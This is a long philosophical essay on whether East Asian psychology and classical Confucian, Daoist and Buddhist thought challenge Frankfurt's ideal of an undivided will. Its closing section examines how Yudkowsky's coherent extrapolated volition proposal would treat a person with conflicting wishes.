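Psychologists disagree about whether good and bad feelings are opposites, like hot and cold, or vary independently. *Culture, gender, and the bipolarity of momentary affect* (Yik, 2007) describes other researchers who find evidence for both views, depending partly on the period they ask about. Suppose one student is miserable every morning and cheerful every evening, while another is calm all day. Asked about the past month, the first will say she often felt good and often felt bad, and the second will say she seldom felt either. In a sample full of such people, good and bad feelings would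 be positively correlated although nobody had felt both at once, and feeling them at different times is not contradictory. The Japanese figure could therefore mean that Japanese students differ widely in how emotional they are, or in how readily they report emotions.

Scollon, Diener and colleagues (2005), in *An Experience Sampling and Cross-Cultural Investigation*, avoided this problem by asking participants about their feelings at many moments of ordinary life and looking at how each person's feelings varied. In all the cultures they studied, pleasant and unpleasant feelings were strongly negatively related within a person, which suggests that people rarely have both at the same time.

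This result seems to conflict with Leu and colleagues' finding that East Asians report more mixed feelings about good events. But good events with a bad side may be too rare to affect an average over many moments, and Leu's participants were describing what a character in a story would feel.

Even frequent mixed feelings would not amount to a divided will. A woman promoted over a friend may feel both proud and sorry, yet have no doubt about accepting the post. Frankfurt accepts that a wholehearted person can have conflicting desires, and he has even less reason to object to conflicting feelings. Her feelings matter to his argument only if she endorses the conflicting wishes that come with them, such as taking the post and leaving it to her friend. The studies of emotion did not measure this.

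### Ten compact discs

Someone who has chosen between two things she likes almost equally may worry about the good points of the one she gave up. Dissonance theory predicts that she will ease this discomfort by coming to like the chosen thing more and the rejected one less. Psychologists call this justifying the choice, or spreading the alternatives.

Heine and Lehman's *Culture, Dissonance, and Self-Affirmation* (1997) compared 64 Japanese and 66 Canadians in Vancouver, where many young Japanese come on working holidays. The participants believed they were taking part in market research on music. Each picked the ten CDs she would most like to own from a list of 40, rated how much she would like each by marking a 118-millimetre line, and ranked them. The experimenter then said that only two of the ten were available, usually her fifth and sixth choices, and offered her one to take home. A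 few minutes later she rated all ten again.

Before the choice, some participants saw false results from a personality test that placed them above either 85% or only 25% of their compatriots on qualities such as loyalty and modesty. Heine and Lehman expected bad results to make people keener to believe they had chosen well. The Canadians spread the alternatives when they had seen no results and, as expected, did so more strongly after bad ones. They did not do so reliably after good ones. The Japanese did not spread them reliably under any condition, even though the bad results upset them at least as much as they upset the Canadians, and they believed those results more than the Canadians did.

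The Japanese participants' ratings changed about as much between the two occasions as the Canadians' did, so they had not simply remembered their earlier marks or kept to the middle of the line. But the changes did not favour the disc they had chosen.

The Japanese participants went on liking the disc they had given up as much as before, but this need not mean that they were content to stay divided. Frankfurt's concert-goer also goes on wanting to see the film. A woman who takes home her fifth choice, still likes her sixth and wouldn't swap them has made up her mind. The Canadian who starts to find fault with the disc he turned down seems, if anything, less at peace with his choice. Heine and Lehman explain the difference by saying that a poor choice is more threatening to someone who prides herself on her judgement than to someone who cares more about her roles and relationships. But a person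 can fear having chosen badly, or not fear it, whether or not her will is divided.

### Choices that reveal a preference

The method also has a flaw shared by most of the older research on choices. Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options can widen even when nobody's liking has changed.

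Suppose Hana's liking for two discs is 65 and 55 millimetres on the line and never changes. Her marks are imprecise, and the first time she rates the discs, both marks land on 60. Offered the two discs, she takes the one she likes more. When she rates them again, her marks will average 65 and 55. The chosen disc has risen by 5 and the rejected one has fallen by 5, so a researcher would record a spread of 10 millimetres and conclude that she had talked herself into her choice. In fact, her choice reflected a preference she already had, which her first marks didn't show. This can happen whenever ratings are imprecise and people's choices depend at least partly on what they like.

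Chen and Risen checked for the effect by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. These people's ratings spread too, although a choice cannot alter ratings already given.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi replied that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. They also noted that the ratings of chosen and rejected items spread apart in experiments on blind choice, in which people choose without knowing which item they are getting. A blind choice can't reveal a preference, so some of the change in preferences is probably real, though the older experiments may have exaggerated it.

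A shared flaw could produce a difference between Canadians and Japanese if it affected one group more. The false spread depends on people choosing what they like, and it shrinks if they choose for other reasons. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, found that preferences and choices were more closely linked among North Americans than among Indians from similar middle-class backgrounds. If Japanese participants also considered other things, such as which disc a flatmate would enjoy, the Canadians would show more spread even if nobody in either group justified their choice. Heine and Lehman's data show no direct sign of this. Fifty-nine percent of the Japanese took the disc they had rated higher, compared with 52% of the Canadians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are close to half because the discs had nearly equal ratings,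 so they are weak evidence of what anyone preferred.

### Choosing for a friend, or in front of one

Later experiments suggest that East Asians do justify their choices, though in different circumstances from North Americans. If they never did, this would be some evidence that they can leave a conflict open more comfortably than North Americans can.

In the four experiments of *Is There Any "Free" Choice?*, Kitayama, Snibbe and colleagues (2004) reminded some participants of other people who mattered to them. The reminder was a questionnaire in three experiments and a drawing of schematic faces in the fourth. Japanese participants came to like the chosen item more and the rejected item less only if they had been reminded. European Americans justified their choices with or without the reminder. According to Kitayama and colleagues, both groups want to remove doubts about themselves, but Americans'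 doubts concern their competence and Japanese people's doubts concern what others think of them.

Hoshino-Browne and colleagues (2005) found that European Canadians justified their choices more when they chose for themselves, while Asian Canadians and Japanese did so more when they chose for a friend.

Chen and Risen's criticism extends to experiments that compare conditions in this way, but the flaw could explain these results only if it were larger for Japanese participants when a face was in view or a friend was going to receive the item. This is possible because people may think harder about what they like when someone else is involved. No one can rule it out without a group that chose after both ratings.

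If the results are sound, they undermine the inference from Heine and Lehman's experiment that Hana would be at ease with her conflict if she came from Osaka. Her decision about the job will affect her parents, and her friends and relatives will have opinions about it, so it is much more like the choices that Japanese participants did justify than like picking a CD from a stranger. The decisions people agonize over tend to involve others, so a difference that appears only in private and trivial choices does not extend to the cases that matter most to Frankfurt.

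### Arguing against one's own view

Dissonance researchers have more often used a method called induced compliance. They ask students to write an essay in favour of something the students oppose, such as higher tuition fees. According to the theory, a student who feels free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what she wrote, so she feels the inconsistency more and shifts her opinion towards the essay.

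Heine and Lehman reviewed this research and found five studies that failed to show the dissonance effect, four in Japan and one of Chinese refugees in Hong Kong, and one Japanese study that did show it. They took the failures as further evidence that dissonance is partly a product of culture.

The failures look different after a large test of the same idea. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They told some students that writing an essay against their own opinions was entirely up to them, and told others to write it. The first group felt freer to decline (6.50 against 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9), but the two groups' attitudes afterwards were nearly the same, averaging 2.60 and 2.66. The first group's attitudes did differ from those of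 students who had written about something neutral, but listing arguments for a position may persuade a person without making her uneasy.

The method failed to produce its central effect in a large international sample, so there is no longer any reason to attribute its failure in Japan to something about the Japanese. But the new result doesn't show that the two regions are alike, because only three of the laboratories were in East Asia, two in Japan and one in South Korea. An average near zero could also hide an effect among some participants. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for further analysis, proposes to test whether the effect is stronger among people with more independent self-construals, using data from 3,822 of the participants.

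One of the older cases Heine and Lehman discuss is a Japanese doomsday sect whose leader had prophesied an earthquake. When the prophecy failed, he tried to kill himself, survived, and later disbanded the sect. In a famous American study of a similar group, Leon Festinger and colleagues reported that believers became more fervent after their prophecy failed. Heine and Lehman conclude that nobody in the Japanese case reduced dissonance by believing harder. But the leader was hardly at ease with contradiction. He seems to have found the gap between his prophecy and the facts unbearable, and he ended it by giving up the prophecy.

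### Trouble making up one's mind

Ng and Hynie (2014) provide the most direct evidence linking dialectical thinking to indecisiveness, a lasting tendency to find decisions difficult and put them off. In Canada, people of East Asian background were more indecisive than those of European background, and naive dialecticism helped explain the difference. Someone who sees truth on both sides of most questions may well take longer to choose between two jobs.

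However, indecisiveness differs somewhat from ambivalence. A man may take an hour to choose a restaurant because he fears a bad meal, even though he cares little about any of them. A person can also decide quickly and still feel torn afterwards. Anxiety could also explain part of the link, since people who score high on the Dialectical Self Scale tend to be more neurotic, and anxious people find decisions hard.

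A critic of Frankfurt needs to show that dialectical people more often have divided wills and that they are no worse off for it. The link, if real, supports only the first claim. Indecisive people mostly do not enjoy being indecisive, and they tend to have low self-esteem. Ng and Hynie's finding therefore fits equally well with the view that dialectical thinking makes it harder for people to make up their minds and leaves them worse off.

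### Goals people call their own

Self-determination theory predicts that people everywhere do better when their goals express their own interests and values than when they pursue goals because others say they should. Sheldon, Elliot and colleagues tested this in the United States, mainland China, South Korea and Taiwan in *Self-concordance and subjective well-being in four cultures* (2004). Self-concordance is their term for the sense that one's goals fit one's interests and values. Sheldon usually measures it by asking people to list their goals and rate how far they pursue each one because someone else wants them to, because they would feel ashamed not to, because they think it important, and because they enjoy it. Researchers add the last two ratings and subtract the first two.

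Self-concordance was equal in the American, Chinese and Korean samples and somewhat lower in the Taiwanese one. In every sample, people with more self-concordant goals had higher well-being. Like most research on consistency, this finding is correlational, and happy people may find it easier to enjoy what they are doing. But self-concordance seems more likely than uniformity across roles to be good for anyone, because it predicted well-being even where psychologists had expected duty to matter more than personal endorsement.

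It also resembles part of Frankfurt's view, since someone who pursues a goal because she values it seems close to identifying with it. But the method scores goals one at a time. Suppose Hana lists "take the job" and "stay near my parents", and values both for their own sake. She scores very high on self-concordance but is still divided. Her ambivalence even depends on both goals being her own, because if she wanted to stay only to avoid a scolding, it would be clearer which goal she identified with. Sheldon and colleagues' results therefore show that Koreans and Chinese benefit from having goals of their own, but not whether conflict between two such goals hurts them.

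De Freitas and colleagues (2018) compared beliefs about the true self in the United States with those in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, three countries that psychologists usually class as interdependent. People in all four countries tended, to about the same degree, to think that a person's true self is morally good. Someone who believes this can side with some of her wishes against others by regarding the cruel ones as less truly hers, much as the father in Frankfurt's example does with his impulse to kill his son. The finding is a reason to doubt that only Westerners distinguish desires that belong to a person from those that merely occur in her.

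Still, the belief helps only when one wish is good and the other bad, so it gives no guidance to Hana, who has no reason to be ashamed of either of hers. Singapore was also the only country in the comparison that could be counted as East Asian, and the participants were judging what people are like deep down, not settling a conflict of their own.

### A study of divided wills

Accepting contradictory traits does not seem to carry over reliably to accepting a divided will. The link is strongest for indecisiveness, though there is little sign that people are content with being indecisive. It is weakest for goals, where Chinese and Korean students look much like American ones. But none of these researchers asked participants whether they had taken a side in a conflict that mattered to them, or whether they wished they had. Without that evidence, it remains unproven that accepting contradictory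 traits means accepting a divided will, and it would be premature to claim confidently either that East Asians want to be of one mind or that they do not.

Some tools for measuring a divided will already exist. Emmons and King (1988) had American students list what they were striving for, compare each pair of strivings to see whether success in one would hinder the other, and say how unhappy success in each would make them. Students with more conflict and ambivalence had more bad moods and more physical complaints. The question about unhappiness comes fairly close to measuring a divided will, because a person who would be unhappy to get what she is striving for may also be against getting it. But she may just as easily dread the effort involved, like someone training for a marathon.

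A better study would start from a conflict that takes a similar form in many countries, such as whether to take in a widowed parent. Researchers could recruit middle-aged adults facing this decision in Japan, China, South Korea and the United States. They should also include Turkey or Italy, where students reject contradiction more firmly than American students do. In an interview, each person would say what wishes she had about her parent, which she regarded as her own, and whether she had decided which to side with. Interviewers should leave contentment out of these questions, so that they don't count being at peace as having taken a side.

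The researchers would measure contentment separately, using daily mood records and reports from a friend, and follow up after a year. They could compare people who had taken a side with people who were still torn, adjusting for how hard each person's situation was, since a parent who is both beloved and impossible may make a daughter both torn and unhappy. If Frankfurt is right, the torn would be worse off in every country, even if they said they accepted being torn. If the cultural psychologists are right, the gap would be smaller in countries with higher scores on the Dialectical Self Scale, and smaller among high scorers within each country. The researchers would also have to measure neuroticism, which overlaps with the scale.

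To learn whether people want to be of one mind, the interviewers would need to ask both whether the daughter would like to know which side she was on, even if she still felt the pull of the other, and whether she would like that pull to stop. Frankfurt's ideal requires only that she know which side she is on, while Zillmer's stricter ideal requires that the pull stop. A woman in Osaka or Chicago might want to know her side but be horrified at losing the pull, because she would no longer miss her father on the evenings when she had decided not to see him.

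## Ideals of an undivided mind in Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought

Classical texts show what East Asian teachers have asked their students to become, though not whether people in Osaka or Seoul want to be of one mind today. Peng and Nisbett traced the Chinese tolerance of contradiction partly to the Confucian *Doctrine of the Mean*, which they read as a teaching about the reasonable middle course. According to Eno (2016), in the annotated translation *The Great Learning and The Doctrine of the Mean*, no term is more central to that text than *cheng*, which translators render as "sincerity", "integrity" or "perfect genuineness". In a person who has *cheng*, feeling, judgement and conduct agree.

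### Cheng and self-deception

The *Doctrine of the Mean* (*Zhongyong*) and the *Great Learning* (*Daxue*) began as chapters of a large anthology on ritual. Tradition credits them to a grandson and a disciple of Confucius, but Eno thinks unknown authors wrote them after the state of Qin unified China in 221 BCE. In the twelfth century the philosopher Zhu Xi placed them among the "Four Books" of Confucianism. For about five hundred years from the fourteenth century, candidates for government office studied his editions, and boys from families that could afford schooling memorized both texts early.

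The *Great Learning* sets out eight stages by which a person improves herself and then her household, her state and the world. At the third stage she makes her intentions *cheng*, which means that she stops deceiving herself. She should respond to good and bad as she does to a beautiful colour or a bad smell, without having to persuade herself. A bad man, by contrast, does wrong when he is alone and hides it when a better person arrives, though the better person sees through him. A good person therefore watches himself most carefully in private. This passage is a precedent, more than two thousand years old, for Jourard's complaint about people who hide behind roles.

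Confucius also expected feeling to match outward form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage from the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, in which he cannot bear to look at someone who oversees mourning rites without sorrow. This fits poorly with the suggestion that people who take their roles seriously will care less about a gap between what they show and what they feel, because for Confucius, taking the role of mourner seriously included grieving.

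*Self-deception, Sincerity, and Zhu Xi's Last Word* (2015) examines a problem that self-deception posed for Zhu Xi. He believed that anyone with genuine knowledge of good and evil does good wholeheartedly. But people seem to know what is good and still fool themselves into doing something else. Zhu Xi was revising his commentary on the subject on his deathbed. In his final version, the self-deceiver tacitly leaves room for thoughts that conflict with his ethical beliefs, partly because he trusts himself too readily. For example, a man might believe he should visit his mother, and never decide against it, but let himself keep thinking about how long the drive is.

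This man resembles Hana if she has hidden her wish for the distant city from herself. Frankfurt did not clearly distinguish wholeheartedness from repression, whereas Zhu Xi made self-deception central to his account.

### Cheng and wholeheartedness

Frankfurt wants a person to be undivided in her support for what she wants. *Cheng* is a broader ideal, which Eno describes as a stable alignment of a person's moral dispositions, outlook, judgement of what a situation calls for, and actions. The father in Frankfurt's example can be wholehearted despite his murderous impulse. The sage in the *Doctrine of the Mean* acts rightly without effort or forethought, so presumably nothing in him pulls the other way, and he would satisfy even Zillmer's stricter ideal. Ordinary people have the more modest task of choosing the good and holding on to it tightly. They need to hold tightly only because something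 might pull them away, which makes them much like Frankfurt's father.

Both the sage and the beginner can see both sides of a mixed case. At the fifth stage of the *Great Learning*, students learn to correct for partiality. According to the text, people rarely love someone and know his faults, or hate someone and know his good points. Eno stresses that the student still loves and hates but no longer lets these feelings distort what he sees. Ruth could therefore love her father and still be clear about the money he drank away. Her resentment is harder to accommodate, because the fourth stage treats anger, fear, anxiety and even delight as unbalancing the mind. The text's everyday test for this imbalance is whether a person eats without tasting her food.

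The standard for success also differs. For Frankfurt, it is a person's own satisfaction with the side she has taken. In the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a person cannot become cheng without being clear about the good, which does not depend on what she endorses. Followers of Mencius, the most influential early Confucian after Confucius, thought that Heaven gives everyone the same moral senses. Followers of Xunzi, his main rival in the tradition, thought that people learn moral norms from society and make them their own. On either view, Hana could be fully satisfied and still be mistaken about whether she was undivided in the right way.

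Frankfurt says that a dreadfully wicked man can be wholehearted, but a wicked man can be sincere without being cheng. Eno's example is someone who is angry with an innocent person and sincerely wants to kill him.

How far the two ideals resemble each other depends partly on how cheng is translated, and scholars disagree about that. *Supplementing Ames on Creativity* (Li, 2018) quotes the philosopher Zhang Dainian, who called cheng "the most unintelligible concept in Chinese philosophy". James Legge, one of the first Western scholars to translate it, chose "sincerity". This works for a person's intentions but not for the claim that cheng is the way of Heaven, since Heaven has no private feelings to express honestly. Donald Munro and A. C. Graham preferred "integrity", meaning wholeness. Roger Ames and David Hall chose "creativity", because they thought a person becomes whole through relations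 with family and community.

Li builds on D. C. Lau's translation of cheng as "being true", under which a person who does not understand goodness cannot be true to himself. An English reader may take this to mean following one's own inclinations. Eno avoids the word "authentic" because it suggests personal quirks that have nothing to do with cheng. On Li's account, Confucians want people to be true to the nature that Heaven has given them.

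A Confucian teacher would therefore ask Hana to find out which choice is right and expect her wishes to follow, whereas Frankfurt would ask her to find out which wish she sides with. The teacher might also have views about the answer, since the *Doctrine of the Mean* ties cheng closely to serving one's parents. *Sincerity (cheng) as a civic and political virtue in classical confucian philosophy* (Rogacz, 2022) extends the point to public life, where cheng serves the common good. A person who became cheng only for her own peace of mind would have misunderstood it.

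### Mencius and the unmoved heart

In the fourth century BCE, a student asked Mencius whether high office would disturb him. Mencius replied that his heart had been "unmoved" since he was forty. The Chinese word for "heart" here, *xin*, also means "mind". Brooks (2013), in *Mencius 2A2 in Context*, dates Mencius's achievement of an unmoved heart to about 345 BCE, when a school of meditation was becoming known, and thinks that he learned from such teachings but disagreed with some of them.

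Mencius did not aim at calm for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy*, he held that the will directs the body's *qi*, the energy behind both bodily movement and emotion. He claimed to be good at nourishing his "flood-like" qi, which he said grows as a person accumulates right actions and starves if she does something her heart cannot approve. She cannot hurry its growth, a point Mencius illustrates with a farmer who killed his seedlings by tugging at them to help them grow. Frankfurt similarly denies that people can become wholehearted simply by deciding to, though he doesn't make wholeheartedness depend on having acted well.

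But an unmoved heart is mainly a defence against fear and ambition, whereas Hana is torn between two good things. Mencius comes closer to her case when he compares wanting both fish and bear's paw, a delicacy, with wanting both to live and to do right. If he cannot have both foods, he gives up the fish, and if he cannot both live and do right, he gives up his life. His choice is much like that of Frankfurt's man who prefers the concert to the film. Mencius says he still wants to live, but he has no doubt about which desire comes first.

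The passage does not help anyone who cannot rank the two dishes. Mencius presents the order of his desires as something anyone still in touch with her heart will see for herself.

### Wang Yangming on knowing and acting

According to *Dynamic Idealism in Wang Yang-ming*, the Ming dynasty general and philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) was the first Confucian to treat knowledge and action as one thing, with knowledge as the beginning of action and action as the completion of knowledge. Van Norden (2024), in *Wang Yangming*, notes that this can be interpreted as denying that weakness of will is possible. Wang held that a son who neglects his parents does not yet know how to treat them, though people would ordinarily say he does, and that selfish desire has come between his knowing and his acting. He illustrated the unity of knowledge and action with an example from the *Great Learning*, our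 hatred of a bad smell, which we feel as soon as we smell it, without a separate decision.

Scholars disagree about what Wang Yangming meant by the unity of knowledge and action. In a draft titled *The Introspective Model of the Unity of Knowledge and Action*, Lederman (2019) interprets "genuine knowledge" as knowledge free from a particular kind of conflict among one's beliefs. Lederman argues that for Wang this requires freedom from conflicting motives, and that anyone free from them is acting virtuously.

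If Lederman is right, Wang Yangming's ideal is closer to Frankfurt's wholeheartedness than anything else in the Confucian tradition, except on whether an undivided person must be good. Frankfurt thinks a person can be undivided in a bad cause, whereas Wang Yangming thinks the mind has known the good from the start, so only the good is left once selfish desires stop interfering. Tiwald (2023), in *Coming to Terms with Wang Yangming's Strong Ethical Nativism*, calls him one of East Asia's most compelling moral thinkers and also one of its most implausible. Tiwald examines Wang Yangming's claim that making oneself sincere can help one grasp everything that matters ethically. A reader who doubts that people are born with so much moral knowledge has no reason to expect an undivided person to be good.

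Wang Yangming also had a practical purpose. He saw contemporaries who never acted because they believed they had to perfect their knowledge first, and as Lederman notes elsewhere, he offered his doctrine as a "medicine" for them. It suits someone who knows what she ought to do and keeps putting it off. Hana may be in that position, or she may have two options that are equally right. In the second case it is hard to see how the doctrine would help her choose, though Wang Yangming might deny that such cases exist.

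### Harmony without sameness

Other Confucian ideas seem more open to plurality. In the *Analects*, the exemplary person pursues harmony rather than sameness, which commentators explain through cooking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *East Asian philosophy* (1998) describes the dish they had in mind as a millet gruel in which the cook brought various local ingredients into relation with one another. Li's *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006) holds that harmony is probably the most cherished ideal in Chinese culture and defends it on the basis of value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values.

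The ancient sources usually describe harmony between people. They compare a minister who agrees with everything his ruler proposes to a cook who seasons water with water, whereas a good minister points out what is wrong with a proposal. A court can have this kind of harmony even if each minister's own views are consistent, so the ideal does not support contradiction within one person.

The idea also applies to the feelings of a single person. In the opening chapter of the *Doctrine of the Mean*, harmony is the condition in which joy, anger, sorrow and pleasure arise and all keep to their proper measure. Ruth's anger would then have a place beside her love, as vinegar has a place in a soup. This is close to what Kitayama and Markus meant by balancing opposite tendencies. It differs from ambivalence, though, because a cook who gets the proportions right has settled how much vinegar to use.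 Ruth doesn't yet have harmony in this sense if she is still deciding whether to open the door to her father.

### Persons made of roles

Ames and Henry Rosemont draw a more radical conclusion from Confucian texts. The essays in their *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016) start from the idea that relationships make a person who she is, and oppose the liberal picture of discrete, autonomous individuals. *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics* (Ames, 2010) contrasts the Greek question of what a human being is, usually answered with a ready-made soul, with the Confucian question of how someone becomes fully human. Rosemont has called a person "the sum of the roles we live" and thinks hardly anything is left over.

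If that is true, there is no underlying Hana who is really quiet, as she is with her parents, or really loud, as she is with her friends. *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* points out that if roles are fundamental, even *ren*, the central Confucian virtue of humaneness, may differ substantially from one role to another. Hana could then be a good daughter and a good friend without being the same in both roles.

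Critics have attacked both the theory and the claim that the early Confucians held it. A reviewer in *Philosophy East and West* (2011) raises the case of societies with oppressive roles. *Role Ethics and Criticism* questions how a theory that told people only to be like others in the same role could criticize how those others behave, as the *Analects* plainly does. Li objects that Ames has reduced persons to relations and departed too far from the ancient Confucian view that human beings have a fairly stable structure.

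The *Great Learning* gives some support to Li. Its advice to be most careful when alone assumes that there is something in a person to watch when nobody else is there. A role ethicist can answer that a son is still a son when he is alone. But the advice is about whether his motives match his conduct, and he cannot learn that from a description of the role.

The theory has a more immediate gap when applied to Hana's decision. She is a daughter and perhaps also a gifted engineer whose colleagues are counting on her. Both sides of the conflict come from her roles, and someone has to weigh them. Even if she does so in conversation with her family, she may still be torn afterward.

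### The Zhuangzi and genuine pretending

The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic that makes fun of Confucians, comes closer to rejecting the unified self. In *Genuine Pretending*, Moeller and D'Ambrosio (2017) interpret it as teaching the skill of playing social roles without submitting to them or letting them define one's identity. Reading Religion's review of the book quotes their view that this skill is an antidote to the unhealthy effects of total commitment to roles, including hubris and depression. For example, a judge who identifies completely with his role may be insufferable in court and lost when he retires, while one who plays it well and knows it is a role avoids both problems.

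On Moeller and D'Ambrosio's interpretation, people would do better not to define themselves by anything as completely as Frankfurt's Agamemnon did. This disagreement with Frankfurt is deeper than any that survey results have shown, because it is about whether people should stand behind their commitments in the way he recommends.

Whether the *Zhuangzi* advocates authenticity is disputed. *Sincerity, Authenticity, and Ancient Chinese Philosophy* acknowledges that readers have typically found an ethics of authenticity in the text, in contrast to Confucian sincerity. According to *Decoding the "Zhuangzi"* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Moeller and D'Ambrosio reject this reading whether authenticity means being true to oneself or creating a unique self.

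Whichever side is right, the *Zhuangzi* also praises an undivided mind. In one story Confucius meets a hunchback who catches cicadas on the end of a pole as easily as if he were picking them up. The man explains that he notices nothing in the world but cicada wings, and Confucius tells his disciples that this skill comes from not dividing the will. In another story, a student who wants to reform a violent ruler is told that he must first "fast" his mind, beginning by making his will one. D'Ambrosio and Moeller themselves, in *Authority without Authenticity* (2018), sum up the text's way of dealing with authority as changing outwardly without changing inwardly. The person who plays many parts keeps a calm and receptive state of mind throughout, rather than a fixed set of commitments.

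### Buddhism: no self, but a collected mind

Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self to unify. Early discourses divide a person into body, feeling, perception, mental formations and consciousness, all of which keep changing. In what tradition counts as his second sermon, the Buddha argues that none of these can be the self, because if one of them were, a person could command it to be as she wished, and she can't. Frankfurt also starts from the fact that desires arise unbidden, but he concludes that people make some of them their own by siding with them.

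Levine's *Freedom of the will or freedom from the will* compares Buddhism with Frankfurt's view of free will, which it illustrates with a man who wants a chocolate chip cookie and wishes he didn't. For Frankfurt, the man's will is free if he can make the wish prevail. A Buddhist meditator would instead watch both the craving and the wish to be rid of it arise and pass, without treating either as her own.

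Buddhist texts nevertheless praise a collected mind. Concentration, *samadhi*, is the last part of the Buddha's eightfold path, and early texts describe it as one-pointedness. The meditator keeps her attention on one thing, often the breath, and brings it back when it wanders. The texts also list doubt among five hindrances to concentration, along with states such as ill will and restlessness, and compare the doubter to a traveller on a dangerous desert road.

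Buddhism and naive dialecticism share a belief in constant change, which may help explain why countries with stronger Buddhist traditions scored higher on the Dialectical Self Scale. But Buddhism doesn't encourage people to remain conflicted, nor does it ask them to resolve a conflict by committing to one of their desires. A monk can concentrate fully on his breath without deciding anything about his family. If he has settled that question, he did so by taking vows, and Buddhists treat even his attachment to being a good monk as something to let go of. Later East Asian Buddhists often spoke of a "Buddha-nature" in all beings, which can sound like a true self, and Buddhists still dispute whether it is one.

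### Unity and authorship

These texts show that East Asians admired and taught inner unity before Western psychologists arrived, which counts against the claim that an undivided mind is only a Western ideal. But the texts come from an educated minority and do not show how many people wanted such a mind. Spiro's warning about a culture's official ideas applies to Confucian ones as well. A boy who memorized the *Great Learning* to pass an examination may have cared little about his intentions.

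Using the word "unity" loosely also risks finding it everywhere. The cicada catcher's concentration, the monk's calm and the sage's goodness have little in common beyond the absence of distraction. The Confucian evidence is the strongest because it concerns the same failing Frankfurt describes. Zhu Xi and Wang Yangming consider it a fault to know what is good and be drawn the other way. But they object to a divided mind because it keeps people from doing good, whereas Frankfurt objects that it defeats itself whatever the person's aims are. Their agreement with him therefore does not support his argument.

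The unity these traditions seek also often differs from being the author of one's own will. Li's interpretation of cheng is the best reason to doubt this. Li holds that people take part with Heaven in establishing goodness, rather than simply being given it, so becoming true to oneself is partly a creative act. But Li denies that human beings create arbitrarily. They have to bring themselves into accord with the Way, and a person who wholeheartedly chose something else would have failed.

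The difference does not simply divide East from West. Augustine, who wrote one of the most famous descriptions of a divided will, thought that only turning to God could heal it. Like Zhu Xi and Wang Yangming, he held that a unified will must be devoted to something good. Frankfurt's readiness to call a wicked man wholehearted is unusual even among Western writers on the unity of the will. Frankfurt also believes that people discover much of what they care about rather than freely choosing it.

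Hana could become undivided in any of these ways, but they would lead to different lives. She might come to see that she ought to stay with her parents and also want to stay. She might discover that she had wanted to move to the distant city all along. Or she might become less attached to both wishes until she could accept either home.

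## What value extrapolation does with a person in conflict

A theory of idealized values identifies what is good for Hana by predicting what she would want under better conditions. The prediction doesn't resolve her conflict. It affects her only if somebody acts on it, as a friend might when choosing her a present, or as a future AI would under Yudkowsky's proposal. If the theory assumes that her wants would be unified under those conditions, others may treat her as if she had already made up her mind.

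### The clauses of Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky put his proposal into one long sentence and then explained its clauses separately, mostly with stories about a man called Fred.

Two of the clauses concern knowledge and thought. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew. Fred's volition also includes any better plan he would think of if he had another week. Some of Hana's conflict may disappear at this stage. If she learned that her new employer would let her work from her home town, she would no longer have to choose. But she might also learn that the job is better than she thought and that her father is hiding an illness, which would leave her more torn.

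The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" is the most relevant to inner conflict. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but a look into his mind reveals that he simply hates Steve and made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Frankfurt's father rejects his murderous impulse himself, but in Fred's case someone else predicts that he would.

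This method settles a conflict only if the person's own ideals condemn one side of it, and Hana is ashamed of neither of her wishes. Yudkowsky also notes that the wish to be a better person can make someone's choices easier or harder to predict. A man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But a man who doesn't know what kind of person he wants to be will be uncertain about many other decisions too. Hana is closer to the second man because she wants to be both a devoted daughter and an engineer with work of her own.

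Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". He doesn't want to predict who someone would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell", so the prediction has to include other people's influence. This part of the proposal fits an interdependent view of the self, because Hana's wishes would develop in the company of her parents and friends.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, so the clause about wishes that cohere does not require each person to be free of inner conflict. Two neighbours who both want clean water have coherent wishes about water, even if each is torn about his marriage.

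Finally, Yudkowsky says people's volitions should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI would ask whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before asking what that volition favours. Hana could answer that she wants both of her wishes included, and the prediction would then contain her conflict unresolved.

### What happens to muddle

Yudkowsky calls self-contradiction "muddle". A person who would regret either choice is muddled, and so is Fred if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky uses a separate term, "spread", for how hard a person's extrapolated volition is to predict. Hana's volition has spread but no muddle if she would take the job in half of her possible futures and be content in all of them, but it is muddled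 if she would be sorry whatever she did. Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Yudkowsky doesn't ask the AI to remove muddle, but the AI gives a muddled wish less weight. He says that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Wishes also count for more when people hold them with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Muddle reduces the weight of a request more than that of a warning, because he wants the AI to be slow to accept a "yes" and to listen carefully for a "no". If muddle and spread together become too great, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down.

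Yudkowsky says his procedure doesn't force people's volitions to cohere, and that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. The procedure doesn't force one person's wishes to cohere either. The AI would measure Hana's contradictions, give her contradictory wishes less weight, and not act if there were too many. It would predict an undivided Hana only if better knowledge, more thought, the company of others or her own wishes about herself would make her undivided.

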